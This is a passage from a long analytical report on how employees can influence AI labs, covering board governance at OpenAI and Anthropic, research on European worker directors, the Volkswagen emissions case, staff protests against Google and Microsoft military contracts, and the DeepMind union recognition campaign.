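Employees have no vote, as employees, for either company's board. Since OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's board chooses its own members. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI's staff don't elect anyone on that committee. Staff at the Munich lab would have to win over a shareholder to get that kind of power over a release.

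Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it the power to elect a majority of the company's directors in stages. Shareholders elect the others. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. As a safeguard for investors, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. This resembles the three-quarters vote that can overrule a German supervisory board, although it changes the governance structure rather than overturning a single decision.

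Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, have both served on their companies' boards, but employees didn't elect them. Employees with voting shares can vote as shareholders where the rules allow it. That gives an early engineer with a large holding far more weight than a new recruit, and contractors who rate answers usually have no shares.

The OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust could hold a staff election and appoint the winner as a director without an act of Congress. Copying the works council would be harder because US labor law bans employer-dominated committees that deal with management over working conditions.

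## What do worker directors change in practice?

European companies have had worker directors for decades. Their experience gives some idea of what would happen if an AI lab gave its staff board seats, although most of the research concerns pay and investment rather than harm to the public.

Economists have made three rival predictions. In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling warned that workers who gained control of a firm would start "eating it up", turning its assets into pay until investors stopped supplying capital. Other economists expect worker directors to improve a company by carrying information between staff and managers and making managers' promises about future pay and promotion easier to believe. A third group expects worker directors to change little, because shareholders can outvote them.

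The argument about investment, which economists call the hold-up problem, works like this. Suppose a company pays c for a machine that adds F to its output, and could resell it for c′. Once the machine is in place, employees can bargain for a share φ of the gain from using it instead of selling it. Buying the machine then pays only if:

F − φ × (F − c′) > c

Suppose a machine costs €1 million, adds €1.3 million and would resell for €400,000, and employees can bargain for part of the €900,000 difference between what it adds and its resale value. If they can get 20 percent, the company keeps €1.12 million and buys the machine. If they can get half, the company would keep only €850,000, so it doesn't buy. The purchase loses money once their share passes one-third. So if board seats raise employees' share, companies with worker directors should own less equipment.

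### The German reform of 1994

Companies with and without worker directors differ in many other ways, so a simple comparison says little. A change in German law gave Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, a better one. Their method had four steps:

1. Until August 1994, almost every German stock corporation had to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board, however small it was. From August 10, new ones had no employee seats unless they grew past 500 staff, while existing ones had to keep theirs.
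2. The researchers compared stock corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after.
3. They made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules hadn't changed. A gap there would reflect the companies' ages or the economy at the time.
4. They subtracted the second gap from the first.

For example, if older stock corporations paid 3 percent more than younger ones, and older limited liability companies paid 2 percent more than younger ones, the estimated effect of the board seats would be 1 percent.

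The cutoff was a last-minute political compromise, and the researchers found no sign that founders had delayed their paperwork to escape the old rule. The rule also changed who sat on boards. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 staff, employees held 29.9 percent of board seats in the older group and 3 percent in the younger one.

Worker directors had almost no effect on pay, and they didn't narrow pay gaps within companies. After adjusting for differences between employees, Jäger and colleagues estimated a pay increase of about 1 percent or less in their main comparisons and could rule out anything above 4 percent. By comparison, American union members typically earn 10 to 20 percent more than similar nonunion workers.

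The results for investment contradict Jensen and Meckling. On the central estimates, companies with worker directors had roughly 55 to 80 percent more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per employee. The estimates are very imprecise, and some are consistent with no increase. In their later overview, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) describe the effect as only "slightly higher capital intensity". Even a real increase might not benefit owners. Worker directors may take a longer view than shareholders do, but they may also help managers pursue growth for its own sake with money that would otherwise go to dividends.

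*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reported that companies with worker directors outsourced less and produced much more of the value of their sales in-house. That effect fell to nearly zero when the researchers switched to a smaller sample with better wage data. The estimated gain in output per employee also shrank, from 16–21 percent to 2–8 percent, which is within the margin of error. The 2019 version also found that worker seats raised the share of women on boards by 15 percentage points and cut the share of people with titles of nobility by more than half.

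The German study mostly describes small companies, because fewer than 7 percent of the younger stock corporations ever reached 500 employees. It also excludes scientific research companies, because German law exempts them from the board rules. The best evidence therefore leaves out the companies most like an AI lab.

Research on larger German companies, where employees hold half the seats but shareholders can break a tie, is less conclusive. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found that companies with half-and-half boards had lower stock market valuations than companies where employees held a third of the seats. But *What Does Codetermination Do?*, a review of the evidence by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), reports that companies don't cluster just below the 2,000-employee threshold, as one would expect if crossing it were so expensive. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider found that employees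 of companies with half-and-half boards were safer from layoffs and earned slightly less, an arrangement that resembles insurance.

### Finland, Norway and France

Finland gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation in 1991, but let each company and its workers negotiate the form. Most chose an advisory council with no vote. If the two sides couldn't agree, employees could claim 20 percent of the seats on a board or management group of the company's choice. In *Voice at Work* (2024), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies above and below the threshold, before and after the law.

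Output per worker rose by about 7 percent in the companies with the new right. Each year, their employees were also about 2 percentage points (14 percent) less likely to lose a job and end up out of work. Wages rose slightly, and voluntary resignations didn't change much. Finland was in a deep recession at the time, so the effect on job losses might be smaller in a boom. Still, this is the best evidence that employees can improve a company by giving managers information, even without a vote.

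Norwegian worker directors sit on the single board that runs the company, as American directors do. Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, followed people who changed jobs. Those who moved to a company with worker directors gained 4 percent in pay compared with former colleagues who moved between companies without them. Their pay was also steadier. When a company's value added fell by 10 percent, wages fell by 0.9 percent at companies without worker directors and by 0.2 percent at companies with them.

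Companies with worker directors are larger and more unionized, and the apparent advantages of having them disappeared once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for these differences. Norwegian employees gain the right to worker directors when their company reaches a certain size. Far more companies have them just above that size, but wages don't jump there. Pay also didn't rise after companies added worker directors.

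France is a useful test because its unions and employers get on badly, as they often do in the United States. A 2015 law extended worker directors to companies with at least 1,000 employees in France. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) found little effect on wages and no harm to company performance, but fewer employees left their jobs and companies used fewer fixed-term contracts. Stricter layoff rules already applied from the same threshold, so the researchers compared changes over time to separate the effect of worker directors from that of the layoff rules. This method works only if the effect of the layoff rules stayed steady.

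### Little influence over strategy

Worker directors themselves report little influence over strategy, which is discouraging for anyone who wants them to oversee AI. Jäger and colleagues report in their review that fewer than 5 percent of Finnish board-level representatives thought they could affect strategic decisions, compared with about 15 percent for wages and 30 percent for working conditions. Swedish chief executives described worker directors as completely inactive when the board discussed strategy. Worker representatives in several countries complained that executives brought them strategic plans only after making up their minds.

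A lab's decision to release a model would probably fall under strategy. If executives have already told customers the release date, a worker director who first sees the test results at the board meeting has little chance of changing it.

Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux (2025), in *Labor empowerment in corporate boards*, found that employee representatives on French boards also had limited access to committees, where directors do much of their detailed work. This would be a serious problem at OpenAI, where a safety and security committee holds the power to halt a release. An employee who sat on the main board but not on that committee would miss its discussions about whether to use that power.

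Worker directors may have some influence that surveys miss. German supervisory boards usually vote unanimously, which could mean that worker directors give in or that executives soften proposals in advance to win their support. The studies of pay and investment would detect large effects of such bargaining, but not small ones, such as a decision to run one more safety test.

### Do worker directors protect outsiders?

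Like safety representatives, worker directors have less reason to object to a danger when it threatens strangers rather than their colleagues, especially if removing it would put those colleagues out of work. Pollution is the closest subject that researchers have studied in any detail.

Bartosch, Nicklich and Jackson (2026), in *Employee Voice and Corporate Governance*, examined German companies and concluded that strong employee voice was a key factor in reducing the companies' environmental impact. They used interviews and qualitative comparative analysis, which scores each company on several conditions, such as the strength of its employee representation, and looks for combinations that tend to occur with lower impact. This analysis can show that strong employee voice and lower impact often occur together, but it can't rule out that good management explains both. The interviews help explain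 how labor representatives used their power.

France offers better evidence of cause, though on a less direct measure. Its laws of 2013 and 2015 brought worker directors to different companies at different times. Companies that gained them became more likely to tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals, particularly if a worker director sat on the pay committee. These pay terms seem to improve companies' social and environmental performance, but that estimate relies on the further assumption that whatever led companies to adopt the terms didn't improve their performance in some other way.

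A lab's worker directors could ask for something similar, such as a bonus that executives lose if they skip a promised safety test. The French result suggests they might get it. But an executive can meet a badly chosen target without making anyone safer, and worker directors may prefer targets that help their colleagues. In companies with stronger codetermination, chief executives' bonuses are more likely to depend on how the company treats its employees.

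Studies of ordinary companies are unlikely to show whether worker directors prevent rare disasters. Suppose that 1 percent of companies commit a major fraud against the public in any decade, and that worker directors cut this to 0.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 companies with worker directors and as many without for ten years. They therefore have to rely on individual cases more than they should.

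### Volkswagen

Volkswagen is the hardest case for supporters of worker directors. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017, and the affair has cost it more than €30 billion.

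Few boards gave labor more power than Volkswagen's. Employees and union officials held ten of the 20 seats. The state of Lower Saxony, which cared about local jobs, held two more, so labor and the state could outvote the other shareholders. A special law also required two-thirds of the board to approve building or moving a factory, which gave labor a veto.

Volkswagen's labor directors also influenced who ran the company. In April 2015 the board's chair, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to push out the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The labor members of the board's leadership committee backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned. Berthold Huber, a former head of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, became acting chair and was still in that post when the emissions fraud came to light. Years earlier, as a worker director at Siemens, Huber had said that codetermination opposes "short-term shareholder interests"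 (quoted in Jäger and colleagues).

No court has found that any labor director knew about the software before September 2015. Piëch reportedly told investigators that he had warned several members of the leadership committee that spring, including Huber and the head of the works council, Bernd Osterloh. All of them denied it, and the company said a law firm it had hired found no evidence for the claim. In 2025 a German court convicted four former managers, none of them a labor director, of fraud over the software.

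The simplest explanation is that nobody told the board. Engineers and managers who cheat a regulator have good reason to hide it from directors, and the shareholders' representatives didn't stop the fraud either. But there was a public clue in May 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in which diesel cars emitted far more than they did in the laboratory. Any member of the supervisory board could have required the executives to report on this, but there is no public sign that a labor director did.

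The labor directors may also have been protecting jobs. Volkswagen wanted to become the world's largest carmaker, partly by selling "clean" diesels to Americans, and growth meant jobs in Germany. The labor side's strongest legal right concerned factories, and the drivers and pedestrians who breathed the exhaust had no vote on the board.

Critics add that labor's leaders had grown too close to management. Klaus Volkert, an earlier head of the works council, went to prison after taking nearly €2 million in secret bonuses from the company. The scandal, which broke in 2005, shows that managers thought labor's goodwill was worth paying for, though it doesn't prove that anyone bought the silence of the labor directors of 2015. Ayres and Braithwaite worried about this kind of capture.

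Others blame the owners and management. Two related families controlled most of the votes, the state held most of the other votes that mattered, and subordinates were afraid to bring bad news to a domineering management. On this view, the fraud would have happened even without worker directors. Companies without worker directors have faced similar accusations. In 2023 the American engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a $1.675 billion penalty to settle US claims over illegal emissions devices in pickup trucks, without admitting wrongdoing.

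Volkswagen's owners and the hidden information probably explain more of the failure than codetermination does. But the company's labor directors had unusual power and didn't use it to investigate a danger to the public, so a few more employee votes wouldn't have solved the problem.

### What carries over to a lab

Worker directors seem no more likely to ruin an AI lab by raising pay than to ruin a German manufacturer. Employees who own shares have even less reason to raise pay at the company's expense. If staff hold a quarter of the shares, every dollar they move from profit to pay reduces their share of the profit by 25 cents.

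The same shares make them less independent of investors when a safety test threatens a profitable release. The worker directors in the European studies mostly represented people who wanted to keep their jobs. A lab's worker directors would represent many people who also want the share price to rise, and in a fast-growing company those gains could be worth more to them than their salaries.

More investment could also have drawbacks. At a German manufacturer it might mean a new production line, but at an AI lab it would mostly mean more computing power, and so larger models sooner. People who think AI companies are moving too fast therefore can't count on worker directors to slow them down.

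The effect on job security looks more useful, because employees who are harder to dismiss may be more willing to report that a test went wrong. But the Finnish and French studies measured job losses in general, not reprisals against people who spoke up, and most American lab staff have weaker protection against dismissal than workers in either country.

The Finnish advisory councils suggest that a lab could get some of the benefit of worker directors without giving employees any board votes. Researchers could meet the executives before each major release and explain what the tests had missed. This would work best when the executives wanted to know, but if they were hiding something, a council that relied on them for information would be no better off than Volkswagen's board.

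A worker director at a lab would need sources of information independent of management. Any employee should be able to take a test result to that director without a manager's permission, and the director should sit on whichever committee decides on releases. Dozens of people at a lab may see a model's test results, so someone would probably want to warn the board of a problem. Volkswagen's board had ten labor representatives, but as far as the public record shows, none of the engineers who knew about the emissions-cheating software went to any of them.

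## Can staff protest stop a company's project?

Employees without a seat on the board can still refuse to work on a project, criticize it in public or quit. In 2018, such protests led Google to give up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse a much broader military deal, but Google confirmed the deal the next day.

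### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to help analysts get through the video from about 1,100 drones. Google's software was supposed to detect and label objects in the footage, which would help the military choose targets. Google won the work that September and tried to conceal it by going through another contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018).

Google's share of the first contract was small, at $15 million over 18 months, according to internal emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). But the sales team expected Maven to eventually bring in $250 million a year, and linked it to a Pentagon cloud contract apparently worth $10 billion over ten years. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the story would be "red meat to the media". A colleague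 in defense sales thought the news would get out anyway and suggested announcing it first, but Google never did.

Gizmodo and The Intercept broke the story in March 2018. Employees then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking the company to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever "build warfare technology" (letter reprinted in IT-Online, 2018). About 4,000 people eventually signed, according to Tom's Hardware. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 70,000 employees (Pulse, *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*), so roughly 6 percent of the staff signed. Nearly a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

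Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, had told staff that the deal was worth only $9 million. The leaked emails contradicted this on May 31, and the next morning Greene announced that Google wouldn't renew the contract. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Press coverage and staff anger reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

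The protesters got Google to stop building AI for Maven, but the project continued. Google kept working on it until the contract ran out in March 2019, so it never had to break an agreement. Another company then took over and used Google's ordinary cloud service for some of the work, according to an executive's email that The Intercept (2019) obtained. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took on the main work, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion program. The US military used Maven to suggest and rank targets in the 2026 war with Iran, with help from Anthropic's Claude, the Washington Post reported.

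### The pledge on weapons

Employees had also asked for a general policy, and in June 2018 Google published its AI Principles. The company promised not to design or deploy AI for:

- weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- purposes that contravene international law and human rights;
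- anything likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

Google's pledge was narrower than the policy the letter had demanded. Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. The phrase "principal purpose" was also open to interpretation. Nobody builds a general-purpose model such as Gemini mainly to injure people, so Google could have argued that the pledge allowed the military to plan strikes with it. Critics could have replied that planning a strike is an "implementation" that directly helps to injure people.

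The pledge was also easy to withdraw. No union had negotiated it, and an arbitrator could not enforce it the way one can enforce the Hollywood contracts. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making them. In *Responsible AI*, Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. The new principles still refer to international law and human rights, but their main test is whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks.

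### Project Nimbus

Google had taken a harder line with protesters even before it dropped the pledge. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract doesn't let either company shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Employees at both companies campaigned against the deal, fearing that the Israeli military would use the technology against Palestinians. Google said the work wasn't directed at highly sensitive or classified military uses.

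In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, to protest the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people, and Google fired 28 employees the next day. The organizers said that Google fired about 50 in all, including some who had only been watching. Google said the protesters had stopped colleagues from working, and it kept the contract.

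### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees who opposed the company's work for the Israeli military had more success. GeekWire reported that they wanted Microsoft to cut all ties with the military. They interrupted company events, camped at headquarters and, in August 2025, occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of them.

That month the Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this, and Microsoft (2025) announced that an outside law firm would investigate. In September the company disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but continued its cybersecurity work in Israel.

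In a memo to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) credited the Guardian, whose sources knew things that Microsoft couldn't see without breaking its promise not to look at customers' data. Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject but didn't credit the protesters. Microsoft had a reason not to credit them, since that might have encouraged more sit-ins. The protests probably made the report harder to ignore, but the Guardian supplied evidence of a violation.

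### The letters of 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and refused the new terms on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked both companies to refuse the same demands. The employees argued that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this would only work if "none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter had more than 200 signatures on February 27 (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) and nearly 900 by March 10 (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reported that more than 100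 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned. Sam Altman apologized for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, while Google's didn't. If the backlash helped win that guarantee, customers probably deserve as much credit as staff.

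Google employees sent Pichai their own letter on April 27, asking Google to refuse all classified military work because staff would have no way of knowing how the military used their models, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, The Next Web reported, and their number later reached about 1,000. Alphabet now has more than 180,000 employees, so the signers were about half of 1 percent of its staff, though presumably a larger share of the people who build Gemini.

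The deal that Google confirmed on April 28 lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It amended an existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). The agreement states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Bullock reads the agreement as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use the government wants.

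Some employees tried private persuasion. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal, including over lunch with Dean and in a direct message to the chief executive (Turner, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). Senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't cave. A Google director left over the military contracts in June (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026), and the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were leaving (Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). By December, there was no public sign that any of this had changed the deal.

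Google still turned down some weapons work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. The company cited a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware reported that internal records seen by Bloomberg showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Google set up its internal reviews after the Maven protest, so the protest may have had a longer effect than the pledge. There is no public evidence that employees campaigned against the contest.

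### The cases compared

| Case | Demand | Share of staff | Tactics | Contract value | Response | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven (2018) | Cancel it and never build weapons | About 6% | Letter, resignations | $15 million at first; Google hoped for $250 million a year | Let the contract expire; made a pledge | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| Google, Nimbus (2021–24) | Cancel it | Well under 1% at the sit-ins | Letters, sit-ins | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Fired about 50 people | No concession |
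| Microsoft, Israeli military (2025) | Cut all ties | No reliable count | Disruption, sit-ins | Not public | Cut some services to one unit; fired several protesters | No public reversal |
| Google and OpenAI, joint letter (2026) | Refuse surveillance and autonomous weapons | Under 1% at Google; unclear at OpenAI | Letter | Up to $200 million per company | Both signed Pentagon deals; OpenAI promised to renegotiate | OpenAI's wording seems somewhat stricter than Google's |
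| Google, classified work (2026) | Refuse all of it | About 0.5% | Letter, resignations | Part of a $200 million contract | Signed the deal | No concession |

The Maven protest drew by far the largest share of staff, but Maven was also the easiest project to leave, because the contract was small and about to expire. Microsoft could end some services by applying terms that the customer had already accepted. The Nimbus contract gave Google no such option. There are too few cases to tell how much each difference mattered.

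### When does a company give in?

Staff leverage has never been very direct, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. It works by making a controversial project so costly to continue that it is "not worth it". A company that cares only about money would give in when:

N × c + B > V + P

Here N is the number of people the company expects to lose if it goes ahead, c is the cost of replacing each one, and B is the other damage to its reputation, such as lost customers and recruits. V is the profit it expects from the project, including profit from later work the project might lead to. P is the penalty it expects for pulling out, such as damages for breaking a contract or retaliation by the government.

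Suppose that in 2018 Google saw a 40 percent chance of getting $250 million a year from Maven for five years, and would have kept 20 percent of that as profit. Then its expected profit, V, was $100 million. These figures and the others below are invented, only to show how the parts fit together.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected departures (N) | 200 | 50 |
| Cost of replacing each person (c) | $0.5 million | $1 million |
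| Other damage to reputation (B) | $50 million | $30 million |
| **Cost of going ahead** | **$150 million** | **$80 million** |
| Expected profit (V) | $100 million | $150 million |
| Expected penalty for refusing (P) | $0 | $200 million |
| **Cost of refusing** | **$100 million** | **$350 million** |
| Result | Gives in | Goes ahead |

On these figures, more than 320 people would have to leave to change the result in 2026, or just over 120 without the penalty.

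The penalty is based on what happened to Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the use of Claude in its systems a "supply chain risk" and ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. In August a federal judge in California called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. Google's managers had no comparable example in 2018, but any company that thinks of refusing now has to consider whether the same could happen to it.

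The model also suggests why Google played down Maven's value. At the same profit margin, the initial $15 million would have earned only $3 million. Losing six employees at a cost of $0.5 million each would have canceled that out, and nearly a dozen left. Maven was worth defending because Google hoped for much bigger contracts.

The force of a staff protest letter depends on how many employees managers expect to leave, not on how many sign. About 4,000 people signed the Maven letter and nearly a dozen resigned, roughly one resignation for every 350 signatures. Managers who remember this have less reason to fear the next letter, unless the signers can show they would leave.

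A company can also limit the damage from protest without dropping the project. It can keep a contract quiet, fire the organizers or make a small concession that satisfies the less committed protesters. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize.

The model leaves out executives' own moral beliefs. Some executives may have agreed with the Maven letter, and others may sincerely believe that a democratic government should have the best AI. Staff who change an executive's mind can stop a project even if nobody threatens to quit.

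### If a rival takes the contract

Protesters often hear that refusing work achieves nothing because a competitor will do it, and the record mostly supports this. Palantir took over Maven. The Israeli unit that lost some of its Microsoft services had planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to intelligence sources in a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI and xAI accepted them.

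But a replacement may take time or do the work less well. If a refusal delays a ten-year program by six months, it prevents about 5 percent of the program's use, which could matter a great deal to the people it affects. Nobody seems to have measured whether Google's exit delayed Maven. Some employees would also object to building a weapon even if someone else were certain to build it, so for them Google's withdrawal was a success whatever Palantir did.

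Whether a company gives in to staff protest also depends on its rivals. Once several competitors have signed similar agreements, critics find it harder to single one company out, and a company that refuses loses business to the rest. Google had several such competitors by May 2026, when the Pentagon named eight companies in agreements on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

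Google and OpenAI staff tried to solve this problem with their joint letter, since a customer can't switch suppliers if every supplier refuses. But if each of eight companies had an independent 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all would refuse would be only 43 percent. In practice companies watch each other, so early refusals could encourage more, but in 2026 the first few companies to sign made it easier for others to follow. A joint refusal would be more likely to work for a product that only two or three labs could supply.

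### Whether layoffs have weakened staff

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had eroded the leverage staff had in 2018. The labor organizers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine make a similar argument in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, an interview with Blanc (2026). Until about 2022, they say, tech workers could easily find another job, so employers gave them perks and often lived up to their values. Then interest rates rose and companies began cutting staff, including AI ethics teams.

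Tan adds that many tech employees work on future products, so a strike wouldn't hurt current profits. When the New York Times' technology staff struck on the day of the 2024 presidential election, nothing major broke. A strike at an AI lab might do more damage if it lasted long enough to delay a model, because falling a few months behind a rival can be expensive.

The fall in signatures from 6 percent of staff to about half of 1 percent could reflect greater fear among employees, but there are other possible causes. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the deal or the letter because Google had never clearly announced its negotiations. Staff also had less time. In 2018 they had about a year between the first news reports and the end of the contract, but in 2026 the letter reached Pichai only a day before Google confirmed the deal.

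Layoffs also affect some employees more than others. A leading AI researcher can still find work easily, and their departure would hurt a lab more than an ordinary engineer's. This may change as AI does more of the research. The same DeepMind researcher said that automation was already shrinking teams and making it harder to push back.

Layoffs probably explain less of Google's decision in 2026 than the government's threats and the company's growing interest in military work. In the example above, if Google had expected 200 people to leave in 2026, as in 2018, going ahead would have cost it $230 million, which is more than the $150 million profit but less than the $350 million cost of refusing, including the penalty.

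Employees have a better chance of stopping a project if they hear about it before the company signs the contract, or while the contract is coming up for renewal. Some DeepMind staff in London now want a union, partly to bring back the 2018 pledge and partly to get a regular say in such decisions.

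## Can the Google DeepMind union campaign win a say over military work?

British law can make Google bargain with a union at DeepMind only over pay, hours and holidays. The union would need Google's consent to get a say over military work. In early December 2026, the London staff behind the campaign were waiting for a ballot on union recognition. Winning it would not give them a right to discuss the Pentagon contract.

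### The campaign so far

Staff began organizing in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped its pledge on weapons, according to a WIRED report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). They went public in May 2026, a week after Google confirmed its classified deal with the Pentagon. The Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for tech workers, announced that its members at DeepMind had voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition.

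Only members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) took part in that vote, as Nolan noted, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff wanted. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives no turnout and dates the vote to May, while Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) dates it to April.

The dispute then moved slowly:

- In early May the CWU and Unite, a large general union, asked Google to recognize them jointly.
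- On May 19 Google declined, but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service.
- The talks failed. John Chadfield of the CWU said management had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise".
- On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides recognition disputes.

The application covers roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, according to WIRED. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, put the figure at 1,200 and reported on December 1 that the vote was coming soon, though nobody had announced a date. The organizers stay anonymous, partly following the example of Serbia's leaderless student movement. Anonymity protects them from reprisals but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how many colleagues they speak for.

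The same unions had already been campaigning for recognition across Google's British workforce of about 7,000, over more ordinary workplace issues. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* mentions the 2023 layoffs, repeated reorganizations and the way Google rates and pays its staff. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records that the two unions took Google UK to the CAC in that campaign too. Google still had no recognized union in Britain in May 2026.

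### What the staff are asking for

The DeepMind campaign has four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries;
- the return of the 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds.

Some supporters want a more permanent role. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might get a seat in the company's ethics reviews, in decisions about deploying models, "or even on the Alphabet board". According to Quartz (2026), the April letter to Google's chief executive had asked for a standing ethics board, with employee members, to evaluate military deals.

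### How a British union wins recognition

A union can force an unwilling employer to recognize it in six steps. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made two of them easier from April 2026.

1. The union asks the employer in writing, and the employer has 10 working days to answer.
2. If the employer refuses but offers to negotiate, the two sides have 20 working days to talk, which they can extend by agreement.
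3. If the talks fail, the union applies to the CAC, which checks that the application meets the legal tests.
4. The two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the CAC decides it.
5. The workers in the unit vote in a secret ballot. If most of them already belong to the union, the CAC can usually skip the ballot.
6. After a win, the two sides agree on a procedure for bargaining, or the CAC imposes one that a court can enforce.

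The new thresholds would make a large difference at DeepMind. The figures below assume a bargaining unit of 1,200.

| | Before April 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| To get the application accepted | 10% of the unit are union members (120 people), and a majority would probably favor recognition | 10% of the unit are union members (120 people) |
| To win the ballot | More yes votes than no votes, and yes votes from 40% of the unit (480 people) | More yes votes than no votes |

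If 600 people vote, 330 of them for the union, the union now wins. Under the old rules, it would have been 150 votes short. The 40 percent rule could block a majority whenever turnout was below 80 percent. The Act also lets ministers cut the membership test to as little as 2 percent.

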